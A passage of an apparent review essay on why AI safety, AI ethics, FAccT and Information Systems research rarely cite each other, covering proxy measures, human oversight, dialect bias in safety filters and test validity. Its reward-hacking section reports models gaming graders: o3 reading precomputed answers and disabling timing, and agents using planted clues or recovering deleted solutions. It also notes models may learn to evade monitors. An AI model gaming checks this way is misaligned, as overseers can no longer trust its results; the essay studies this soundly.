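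AI safety research has grown even faster than the big conferences. In the collection by Silva and Oduro, 59 percent of the safety papers date from 2025, and only about 15 percent existed at the start of 2024. An Information Systems article that entered review then and was published at the end of 2025 would therefore appear to ignore most AI safety research, unless its references were updated.

The delay also discourages citation in the other direction, because an alignment team that wants evidence about the latest models won't find it in a journal article that took two years to appear. Hobbhahn told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Some of this impatience is reasonable, since findings about an old model's abilities go out of date, but findings about people last longer. A recruiter who stopped checking a hiring tool's recommendations in 2019 probably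 did so for reasons that still apply.

Speed is a much less convincing explanation for why alignment researchers ignore FAccT, which meets every year and publishes quickly. If they were merely rushed, they should cite recent FAccT papers about as often as equally recent and relevant papers from other conferences. No one has tested whether they do. Growth also can't explain why researchers prefer one new paper to another on the same subject, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

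### Where the explanations disagree

The next table compares five pairs of fields that seem separate. The evidence is strongest for vision and language processing, where researchers have counted references, and weakest for Information Systems and alignment.

| Pair | Shared subject | Similar evidence | Public quarrel | Mostly separate outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision and language processing | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
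| Newcomers to interpretability and language processing | Yes | Yes | Minor | Partly |
| Information Systems and human-computer interaction | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| FAccT and alignment | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Information Systems and alignment | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Only one pair has a serious public quarrel, so fields can separate without one. They can also separate despite a shared subject or similar evidence. Every pair in the table has at least partly separate outlets, which favours Whitley's explanation. But the table includes only fields that are apart, so it can show that a cause is unnecessary, but not that separate outlets are enough to keep fields apart. Computer vision has its own conferences, yet vision papers cite machine-learning papers freely, probably because vision researchers need the methods.

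The most plausible explanation combines subject, usefulness and reputation. Researchers cite outside work when they need it to finish a paper or when the people who evaluate them expect to see it, and most research on AI harms from the other three communities currently meets neither condition. Different standards of evidence make the problem worse, especially for interviews and other qualitative work. Differences in speed probably matter most between alignment and Information Systems. Hostility between safety and ethics researchers may affect their tone more than how often they cite each other. The effect of money is the hardest to judge, because nobody has separated it from the effects of where researchers work and publish.

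Most ethics papers in the conference collection appeared at the same general conferences as the safety papers, yet the two fields rarely discuss each other, which counts against the importance of reputation. However, these conferences match papers to reviewers by expertise, so a fairness paper and an alignment paper at NeurIPS may have no reviewer in common. To check this, researchers would need to know who reviewed each paper, and conferences keep most of that information secret.

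Researchers could test the explanation without those records by finding people who have written for both FAccT and a machine-learning conference and comparing their reference lists across papers on similar subjects. Some such people must exist, because about half of the repeat authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection have published on both safety and ethics. A person's training stays the same from one paper to the next, and within a year or two their employer and their opinion of the other side usually do too. If someone cites FAccT work at FAccT but not at NeurIPS, the likely reason is the audience.

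## What each community misses: four problems studied separately

Two groups of researchers can each publish half of a useful finding without realising it. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known example in 1986. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Some medical researchers had reported that patients can have unusually thick blood, and others had reported that fish oil makes blood less thick. The two groups didn't cite each other, and nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help.

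In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) call two bodies of research complementary if together they reveal something that neither reveals alone, and noninteractive if neither cites the other and other papers rarely or never cite them together. If one literature shows that A affects B, and another shows that B affects C, then A might affect C. People who read only one of the literatures are unlikely to think of this hypothesis, which would still need to be tested.

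*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a small trial in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks of fish oil, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients with the primary form of the condition, which is not caused by another disease, benefited. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted an early report of this trial as support for the whole approach. That is a little generous, because the doctors justified the trial by the known effects of these fatty acids on blood vessels and may have had the idea independently.

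Useful combinations are also hard to pick out. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that ranked possible links to Raynaud's by how many connections they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th. Most gaps between literatures are probably not worth closing, and finding the ones that are takes someone who knows both subjects.

Safety and ethics papers mention each other in passing fairly often, so the communities that study AI harms are not noninteractive in Swanson's strict sense. They are more like two of the seven examples that Swanson and Smalheiser describe, both about Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had already linked the disease to the drugs in question but had missed particular connections. The four problems below test whether researchers studying AI have missed connections in a similar way.

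### Measures that stand in for goals

Managers, hospitals and AI developers all have to replace what they want with something they can measure. The management scholar Steven Kerr described the result in "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975). Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Another of Kerr's cases was an insurance company that said it paid for performance. But an outstanding rating earned only a percentage point or two of salary more than an ordinary one, while repeated absence could cost an employee the whole raise. Staff therefore had a much better reason to turn up than to work well. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for objective measures and highly visible behaviour.

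Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a similar substitution inside an algorithm, in "Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations" (2019). American hospitals used the tool to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. It didn't use race, and it predicted each patient's future medical costs. The harm arose in three steps:

1. The hospital wanted to find the sickest patients, but the developer trained the tool to find the most expensive ones.
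2. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients who were equally ill, partly because they had less access to care.
3. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. Two of the researchers had presented an early version of the work at FAccT, and *Whose Safety?* lists the study among the empirical work from which AI ethics grew.

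Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, and the model they study is now usually an agent, a system that can run programs and take many steps by itself. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. When the testers asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program, it wrote one that looked up the answer the scoring software had already calculated, and it also disabled part of the timing. The testers then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

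How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR caught it in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. Cheating may have been more common on the research tasks because o3 could see all of their scoring code. On one task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. People who took the same tests could earn more with a higher score, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. A few had started their clocks late.

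The problem has continued in newer models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents tasks in ten categories, most with a planted clue that led to the answer. For instance, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image file pointed to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the clue didn't count as cheating, but trying to use the coordinates did. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for Grok 4.7. In one protein-design task, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that it shouldn't look at a colleague's designs, and opened them in its next action. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every model tested on hard programming tasks tried to game the reward. Some recovered deleted versions of the code that contained the official solution.

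Someone who had read only these alignment papers might look for the wrong fault in the hospital's tool. A search for reward hacking would have found nothing, because the tool predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the harm by comparing a separate measure of illness between groups. An alignment team could do the same by checking whose results suffer when a reward is a poor substitute for the goal.

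*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the alignment research, gives readers of the hospital study reasons to doubt that a better label solves the problem. Any reward compresses a complicated goal into a simpler signal, and the harder developers train a model on that signal, the more the model exploits whatever the signal leaves out. The survey therefore recommends limiting how far training can move the model, updating the measure as the model changes, and checking the individual steps as well as the result. A hospital that replaced its cost predictor with an agent would need some of these methods even if it had chosen a good label.

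Kerr's work helps explain why organisations choose poor measures. The billing data were already available, and illness is much harder to summarise. Without that explanation, a developer might fix one label but keep the habits that will produce another bad one.

The alignment papers do little to direct readers to this other work. *CheatBench* lists 42 references but cites nothing from Kerr, Obermeyer, FAccT, Information Systems or management research. METR's article refers only to AI research. The hospital study would be a natural example for either, because it shows a poor measure harming patients outside a test.

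The counterexamples mostly come from economics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an alignment paper, cites a textbook on the principal–agent problem, which concerns how to pay people whose work you can't fully observe. It also cites a paper on Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it for control. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield went further in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" (AIES 2019), comparing a reward function to an employment contract. Neither can list everything that matters, so people at work also rely on laws and shared norms.

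Phan and colleagues reach nearly the same conclusion without citing that paper. They argue that nobody can list every way to do a task dishonestly, so an agent should follow the common-sense expectations of the situation. This looks like the kind of rediscovery that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about, where one field develops an idea that another already has, although people at the Center for AI Safety don't need contract theory to know that an interviewer expects honest work. The theory would be more useful for the next step, deciding how to write and enforce rules that are bound to be incomplete.

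### People overseeing AI

The European Commission's expert group listed human agency and oversight first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Human oversight is popular because it seems to keep a responsible person in charge. Three lines of research, in very different settings, have examined whether people can provide that oversight.

Alignment researchers call their version scalable oversight, and they are most concerned with AI systems that know more than the people checking them. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak model in place of a human supervisor, training GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When they adjusted the training so that GPT-4 could rely on its own confident answers, it often performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It outperformed the weak model but did worse than it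 could when trained on correct answers.

Another method is debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help.

The advantage shrinks as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured general ability on the Elo scale used in chess. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger side should win about ten games in eleven, the overseer succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debates but only 9 percent in a war game.

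For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, whose work on algorithms in government has also appeared at FAccT, reviewed 41 such policies and compared them with research on how people use automated advice. People judge this advice poorly, often following bad advice and rejecting good advice. Green concluded that most overseers can't do what the policies require. The policies can also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the employee who has the last word, and that employee may get the blame when something goes wrong.

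Green would require agencies to show, before they use a tool, that it is appropriate and that their plan for human oversight works. The public could then review that evidence.

In "To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments" (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied oversight by observing radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists used AI tools to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer or estimate the age of a child's bones. In all three departments, the tools' results often differed from the doctors' judgments and came with no explanation, which left the doctors less certain than before.

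Only the lung specialists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of checking those results, such as going back to the image to work out what the tool might have responded to. The doctors in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI contributed little to their decisions. All three departments had an expert overseeing an AI tool on paper, but the expert's and the tool's judgements informed each other in only one.

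An alignment researcher who hasn't read the hospital study could easily overestimate how much a better oversight method will achieve. Participants in a debate experiment have agreed to spend their time judging debates, but a radiologist with a queue of patients may reasonably decide that disputing a machine's output isn't worth the delay. Green's review adds that an overseer can be useful to an organisation as somebody to blame, which an experiment measuring accuracy wouldn't detect.

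Readers of Green and the hospital study would miss how much harder oversight becomes when the AI is the better expert. The radiologists could compare the tool's answer with their own, but that helps much less when the supervisor can't do the task. METR found that recognising a cheat sometimes required familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code, and expects cheats to become harder to recognise as models improve. It also warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Nothing in the hospital study would prepare a manager for that, because the radiologists' tools weren't evading their checks.

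Combining these findings as Swanson did suggests an experiment that none of the three groups would be likely to think of alone. The radiologists struggled because the tools gave no reasons, and debate produces reasons, so it might help the departments that ignored their tools. It might also fail there if the real obstacle was lack of time. A trial in a working hospital could compare the two explanations, and alignment researchers would learn whether debate works in routine practice.

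No one has counted how often these three lines of work cite each other. Green's review and the hospital study came out in the same year, so neither could easily have used the other. The three alignment papers came later and could have drawn on both, so their reference lists are a fairer test. Green did look well outside computer science, to psychologists' research on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

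A count based only on the eleven premier Information Systems journals would miss the hospital study, one of the discipline's most useful studies of AI oversight. Levina and Lebovitz work in Information Systems, but they published the study in *Organization Science*, a management journal that isn't among the eleven.

### Safeguards that cause harm

A safeguard can harm the people it should protect. The clearest evidence concerns African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that many Black Americans speak. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when the researchers prompted them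 to consider a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race.

Developers then used similar classifiers to make language models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Albert Xu and colleagues tested several of these methods. The treated models became worse at continuing text, especially text in African American English or text that mentioned minority groups. Certain words and spellings happened to appear more often in the offensive posts in the toxicity data, so the methods partly steered the models away from a dialect rather than from abuse.

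Training on human preferences can have a similar effect. It usually relies on a reward model, which learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Joel Mire and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American English and standard American English. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American English texts. The models also tended to give those texts lower scores, and gave higher scores to replies in standard English even when the user had written in African American English.

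Preference training may also hide a bias without removing it. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements in African American English and standard English and asked for decisions about the speakers, without mentioning race. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 percent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 percent of the time. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about Black people more positive but didn't reduce the prejudice against the dialect. A test that only asked the models about Black people would therefore have suggested that the training had worked.

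*Whose Safety?* lists papers on this kind of harm from six conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classifies all of them as treating it as a matter of ethics. None of the 91 safety papers that were mainly about evaluating harm and trustworthiness made race a central or substantial topic, although that category explicitly includes biased outputs.

A safety researcher who read only those 91 papers could test a filter, see toxic output fall and conclude that the filter was an improvement. The researcher would miss its effect on speakers of a particular dialect unless someone chose to measure it. Companies' own safety rules rarely require that measurement. Silva and Oduro found that most leading developers' frameworks for when a risk demands action have no trigger for racial harm. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions because both cover discriminatory outcomes.

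The division between safety and ethics is less sharp in the papers themselves. Xu and colleagues began their abstract by saying that language models must be "both safe and equitable", and they named the detoxification methods they were criticising. They also described the failure in terms an alignment researcher would easily understand, as brittleness under distribution shift, one of the five problems in the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues.

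Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind, a leading AI company, published *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* in the same year as Xu and colleagues' paper. They too found that reducing toxicity made models worse at handling the dialects of marginalised groups. When people read the text that the automatic classifier still rated as highly toxic after strong detoxification, they often disagreed with the classifier. As in the previous problem, the score had become a poor substitute for the goal.

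*Aligned but Blind* (Lihao Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that alignment training had increased models' implicit racial stereotypes, and used interpretability methods to trace part of the effect to the models' early layers. When a word such as "black" could refer to either a colour or a race, the trained models were less likely to represent it as race, which probably kept their safeguards from activating. Very few interpretability papers mention harm to people, but this one shows that interpretability methods can help explain it.

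Ethics researchers could also miss relevant findings from alignment research. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how further training exaggerates whatever a reward model wrongly prefers, such as longer answers or flattery. Mire and colleagues showed that reward models wrongly prefer standard English. The dialect bias in a finished model might therefore be larger than the 4-point gap in its reward model suggests, and might grow as developers train the model further. Researchers could test this by measuring the bias at several points during training. If the bias grows, the usual remedies for reward hacking might also reduce discrimination.

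A weaker filter would wrongly flag less harmless text written in dialect, but it would also let through more abuse, some of it aimed at Black people. Studies of dialect bias measure the first effect and most safety tests measure the second, so neither literature can settle the conflict by itself. A developer needs both measurements for the same filter, and preferably some evidence about what the affected users would choose.

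### What a test score proves

All three previous problems involve trusting a number. A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Several communities have studied validity in AI, but there is little sign that they discuss it with one another.

In the Information Systems study, "Is AI Ground Truth Really True?" (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf observed managers at a large American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. The developers reported high accuracy for all five, but none met the managers' expectations in practice.

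The explanation lay in the "ground truth", the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train and test a model. Qualified experts had supplied these answers, so the managers had seen no reason to doubt them. But experts often disagree about difficult images, and a label records only the conclusion. In daily work, doctors handle this uncertainty using other information and practical skills that no label captures. The tools had learned the experts' answers without the methods that made those answers dependable. If a tool's reported accuracy were 95 percent, that would mean only that it agreed with some experts' labels 95 percent of the time.

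Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach approached the same problem through social science in "Measurement and Fairness", presented at FAccT in 2021. They pointed out that many AI systems try to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of committing another crime, so developers have to use a substitute, such as whether the police arrest the defendant again. Social scientists check, among other things, whether such a measure covers everything it should and whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach argued that some disputes about fairness are really disputes about what the system is measuring.

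Safety researchers have a version of this problem. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared many language models' scores on safety tests with their scores on tests of general ability. On many of the safety tests, more capable models scored higher. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

*CheatBench* shows how much a safety score can depend on the set-up. Agents run inside software that gives them tools and passes on their actions. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6 percent of cases on average with its own company's software, and in 96.6 percent with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, at 51.7 and 49.2 percent. In a chess task, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating. Phan and colleagues sensibly conclude that a low score means only that an agent didn't take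 these particular opportunities to cheat, not that it never cheats.

Human-computer interaction researchers have asked the more practical question of whether a good score is good enough for the job. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, collected 774 examples of AI systems, 261 of which had caused harm. They looked for gaps between the performance a task needs and the performance developers can realistically achieve. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is fine for voicemail, where the listener can guess the missing words, but would be unacceptable for a court transcript.

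These researchers look for different faults. Suppose a company reports that its new agent passes 98 percent of a safety test. Ren and colleagues would check whether the score rose only because the agent is more capable. Lebovitz and colleagues would ask who decided the correct answers and how sure those people were. Jacobs and Wallach would ask what the company means by safety. Saxena and colleagues would ask whether a 2 percent failure rate is tolerable where the agent will work. The company could satisfy any one of these groups and still have very little evidence that the agent is safe.

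They would also help with the other three problems. Sap and colleagues found that the labels in toxicity data changed when labellers thought about dialect, a ground-truth problem much like the hospital's. The cost label in the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues examined is a clear example of a measure that doesn't cover what it should. A safety team that knew the hospital research might check its toxicity labels before training a filter on them.

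The citation evidence for this problem is mixed. Saxena and colleagues cite across communities. They took some of their cases from lists of harms published at FAccT and relied on FAccT research showing that many harmful systems don't work. *CheatBench* cites neither "Measurement and Fairness" nor the hospital study of ground truth. But it doesn't cite *Safetywashing* either, although Phan, Ren and Dan Hendrycks worked on both papers. These three know their own work, so a missing reference is weak evidence that researchers haven't read a paper.

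Timing also matters. The FAccT paper and the hospital study came out within about six months of each other in 2021, and journal articles in Information Systems often spend years in review. The two papers therefore probably reached similar conclusions independently, which makes those conclusions slightly more credible.

### What each community lacks

Information Systems researchers lack technical knowledge of current models and of failures that haven't yet appeared in organisations. Their hospital studies explain well how doctors treat a tool that reads images, but those tools couldn't search a computer for the answer key. A manager who relied on this research would know that staff may ignore an AI system or accept its results too easily, but would have little warning that the system might deceive them. Researchers can't wait for such failures to appear in organisations, because by then the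 failures will have harmed someone.

FAccT researchers are good at finding out who gets worse results from a system, but they know less about how heavy training changes it. A fair measure may not stay fair once a capable model starts to exploit it. They could also use more evidence about what happens after an audit. If radiologists in two out of three departments make little use of an AI tool, its error rates are a poor measure of the care patients receive there.

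AI ethics has the clearest account of what people are owed but the least evidence about whether its demands are workable. "Keep a human in charge" is a good principle, but Green's review and the hospital study both suggest it can fail even when an organisation follows it. Ethicists need the experiments on oversight to know what they can reasonably require, and the field studies to know what burdens those requirements will impose.

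Alignment researchers lack evidence about the people a system affects and the people who are supposed to supervise it. They have learned a great deal about how models exploit bad measures, but have given less attention to why organisations keep choosing such measures and which groups this harms. The research on dialect bias should worry them most, since it shows their own methods causing harm that they don't usually test for.

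## Whether the separation is a fault, and what has reduced it

The missed findings are a good reason to want more contact between these communities. But contact also has drawbacks, and a research community may sometimes do better if its members know less about each other's results.

### Reasons to stay apart

The simplest argument for separation is that it lets researchers specialise. Their time is limited, and someone who tries to follow four literatures will probably know less about each. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more joint work, but they accept that people who ignore the dispute between safety and ethics can avoid divisive arguments, keep their funding out of political fights and work on concrete projects. They also warn that a forced synthesis could weaken research that is better done independently.

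Separation can also protect a small field from a larger one that would set the terms of any joint work. *Studying People to Study AI* gives human-computer interaction as a precedent. That field grew out of computer science and engineering. Later researchers brought in ideas from cognitive science and philosophy, but their colleagues often sidelined or misread qualitative work. Getting that work accepted took deliberate advocacy.

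Something similar may be happening in AI research. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 language-processing papers about making AI behaviour socially desirable. Annotators labelled each paper's aim, most often as "underspecified". The most common stated aim was safety. In 75 papers, alignment meant optimising a model for preferences, and the available data largely determined whose preferences those were. Authors rarely gave a theoretical reason for such choices, although social scientists have spent more than a century working out how values, norms and morals differ.

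A sociologist could reasonably take this as a warning that technical researchers will borrow the vocabulary without the theory. But it could equally show what happens when too few sociologists take part.

### When knowing less helps

The most interesting argument for separation is that independent groups are less likely to make the same mistake. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one.

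1. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66.
2. Each works on the treatment that seems best, so only the last two test the new one. The old treatment is already well understood, and more work on it reveals nothing about the new one.
3. By bad luck, both tests come out slightly against the new treatment. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.
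4. All four researchers hear both results and revise their estimates. Even the most optimistic now puts the probability below 0.5.
5. Everyone returns to the old treatment, so no new evidence arrives and nobody discovers the mistake.

The most optimistic researcher's revised odds are

(0.66 ÷ 0.34) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)² ≈ 0.86

which is a probability of 0.46. If she had heard only her own result, she would have put the probability at about 0.56 and run another test. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, so this kind of failure need not be rare.

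Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups everyone saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a circle and each saw only two neighbours' results. The circles settled on the better treatment more often, because a run of misleading results reached only a few people while others kept testing. They also took much longer, because results favouring the better treatment spread slowly too.

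The model makes the strong assumptions that researchers always work on the option they currently prefer, that they learn nothing about the new option from working on the old one, and that they know in advance which few success rates the new option could have.

The problem also has to be very hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50 percent of the time and the new one 50.1 percent. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model with other settings. When the new option succeeded 51 percent of the time, the circle's advantage was only about 2 percentage points, and at 53 percent it had practically disappeared. Larger groups also gained little from the circle. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the circle always found the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12 percent of the time,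 but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting links is poor advice, because researchers can rarely know beforehand how hard their problem is. They do think a field benefits from some temporary disagreement, which researchers can maintain by continuing to test ideas they don't currently favour. They also mention a model in which better-connected groups did better when some researchers pushed a conclusion whatever the evidence. That matters for AI because companies pay for much of the research on their own products.

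Even if Zollman's result holds, it gives only limited support for the present separation. The simulated researchers all work on the same question, whereas the four communities mostly ask different ones. Not knowing about an audit of hiring software, for example, doesn't protect an alignment researcher from premature consensus. The argument applies better to questions the communities share, such as whether people can supervise an AI system.

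Members of Zollman's most reliable groups also had few links but were not cut off from each other, and each member's contacts tended not to know one another. AI safety researchers are densely connected to each other, so a misleading result could spread quickly through their field even if they rarely talk to ethicists. Taken literally, the model supports loosening ties within AI safety more than it supports cutting ties between safety and ethics.

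Some evidence from real science suggests that independence helps. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared 51,292 published claims about how drugs affect genes with the results of automated experiments. Among 2,493 claims that had more than one published finding, claims were more likely to hold up if the teams behind them had fewer authors in common and used more varied methods. On each measure, the odds that a claim held up were about six times as high at the most independent end of the scale as at the least independent.

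Papers that shared an author agreed with each other 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent for papers with no shared author. Some of that extra agreement may come from shared habits or a reluctance to contradict colleagues.

This is a correlation in biomedicine, and it concerns separate teams that tested the same claim. The closest match among the four communities is probably the pair of 2021 papers on what a test score proves, one from FAccT and one from Information Systems. The two papers agree, but only someone who reads both would notice.

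### What separation costs

Critics of the separation usually say that researchers waste effort rediscovering what others already know. There are plausible examples, such as alignment researchers arriving at ideas already known in contract theory, but there is no estimate of how much work is repeated. Some repetition is also useful, for the reasons Danchev and colleagues give.

Missed side effects have much better evidence, above all the experiments on safety filters and African American English.

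Bo and colleagues add a warning from explainable AI, a field that tries to make models give reasons for their answers. Researchers in that field built technical methods assuming that explanations would help people work with AI. Others tested this on people and found that explanations could make users rely on a model too much and reach worse decisions. Bo and colleagues fear that safety researchers will repeat the mistake on a larger scale by building safeguards before anyone has studied how people respond to them.

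### Divided advice to governments

Roytburg and Miller argue that each community gives governments an incomplete account of what aligned AI would be. They complain that the *International AI Safety Report* concentrates on technical control and existential risk and largely neglects bias and fairness. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, by contrast, gives detailed guidance on fairness but offers few technical solutions and doesn't deal with long-term catastrophe.

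Their complaint about the safety report concerns the first edition, from January 2025, and is overstated. That edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, according to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The complaint fits the second edition better. Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed it to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and none of its eight sections on particular risks is about bias or discrimination. They meant it to complement work on broader concerns such as fairness and human rights, including work by a new United Nations scientific panel.

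This division of labour is sensible if governments read both sets of advice. It works less well for problems that fall between the two sets, such as a safety filter that discriminates. Roytburg and Miller show that the documents differ, but they don't give an example of a government that made a worse decision as a result.

The report is also one of the better examples of people from both sides working together. Its writers include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has studied the divide, and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, a safety organisation. The informal reviewers included Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote the FAccT paper on measurement, and the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Marius Hobbhahn. Counting the report's references by community would show whether it draws on both literatures, because a mixed group of contributors can still rely mostly on one side's work.

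### Attempts to connect the communities

The most direct attempt to reduce the separation is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its second annual conference, in Paris in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*.

The conference does attract a mixed crowd. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through it, and their survey respondents included 32 technical researchers, 26 sociotechnical researchers, 25 in governance and 10 who work on normative questions. They also recruited elsewhere to fill gaps, so the conference may be less balanced than their sample.

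The papers are mixed too. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference, published in July 2026, include tests of whether advanced models can act stealthily, a study of bias in multimodal content and a proposed treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. But papers in the same volume need not cite each other, and Roytburg and Miller point out that even IASEAI's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks. It is too early to tell whether the conference has changed citation habits. In a few years, researchers could compare what its regular authors cited before and after they first attended.

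Others have tried to widen the definition of safety. In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* that technical work alone can't make AI safe, because harm also depends on the people and institutions around a system. That year, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed testing what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes a similar call, describing safety as a property of a whole system, including its organisation, economics and culture. The title refers to AUC, a common measure of a classifier's accuracy. The paper draws a comparison with car safety, which aims to make crashes survivable because nobody can prevent them all. An Information Systems researcher would find much of this familiar.

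Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that these calls might explain why more safety papers than ethics papers combine topics from both fields without discussing the other side's positions. If so, the calls have done more to bring the two fields' topics together than to get researchers to engage with each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say it remains unclear what "sociotechnical AI safety" means in practice and how it differs from other safety work. Dönmez and Falenska found vague aims in alignment papers, which makes that doubt more credible, although they studied only language processing and didn't count citations.

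The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues released in 2024, puts both sides' concerns in one catalogue. The first version collected 777 risks from 43 existing frameworks and sorted them into seven domains, so discrimination and misaligned goals appear in the same list. This makes unfamiliar risks easier to find, but a researcher can cite the catalogue without reading the work behind it. Researchers could check whether papers that cite the repository also cite more work from outside their own field than similar papers do.

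### What the proposals would change

One of Roytburg and Miller's three recommendations is to create shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. A benchmark like this would give each side a practical reason to use the other's research, and it might have caught the dialect problem. But it would suit technical researchers best, because they already prefer benchmarks, and interviews and fieldwork could easily still be left out.

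They also want joint conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write together, with review panels drawn from both sides. Mixed panels are probably the most useful part because they would change who judges the work, and reputation seems to be one of the main causes of the separation. Meetings alone may not be enough, since they failed to bring Information Systems and human-computer interaction together. Compulsory co-authorship also risks what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing", where a technical team adds some research on people for show.

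The third recommendation is to combine methods. Ethics researchers could use interpretability to audit models, and safety researchers could decide which values a model should follow through participatory design, in which affected people help shape a system. This would address the communities' differences over evidence, because people who have used a method can judge it better. It is also the easiest recommendation to start on, since a single team can do it without waiting for a conference or funder to change.

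Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify five openings for joint research, based on the 163 papers in their collection that engage with the other field or integrate its concerns.

| Opening | What researchers would study | Cause of separation it would act on |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of evaluations | What a test of an AI system can prove | Different evidence |
| Conflicts between safeguards | When one protection weakens another, and who is harmed | Different subjects |
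| Open models | Misuse together with unequal power and access | Different subjects, and some of the hostility |
| Many AI systems together | Collusion and shared failures | Different subjects |
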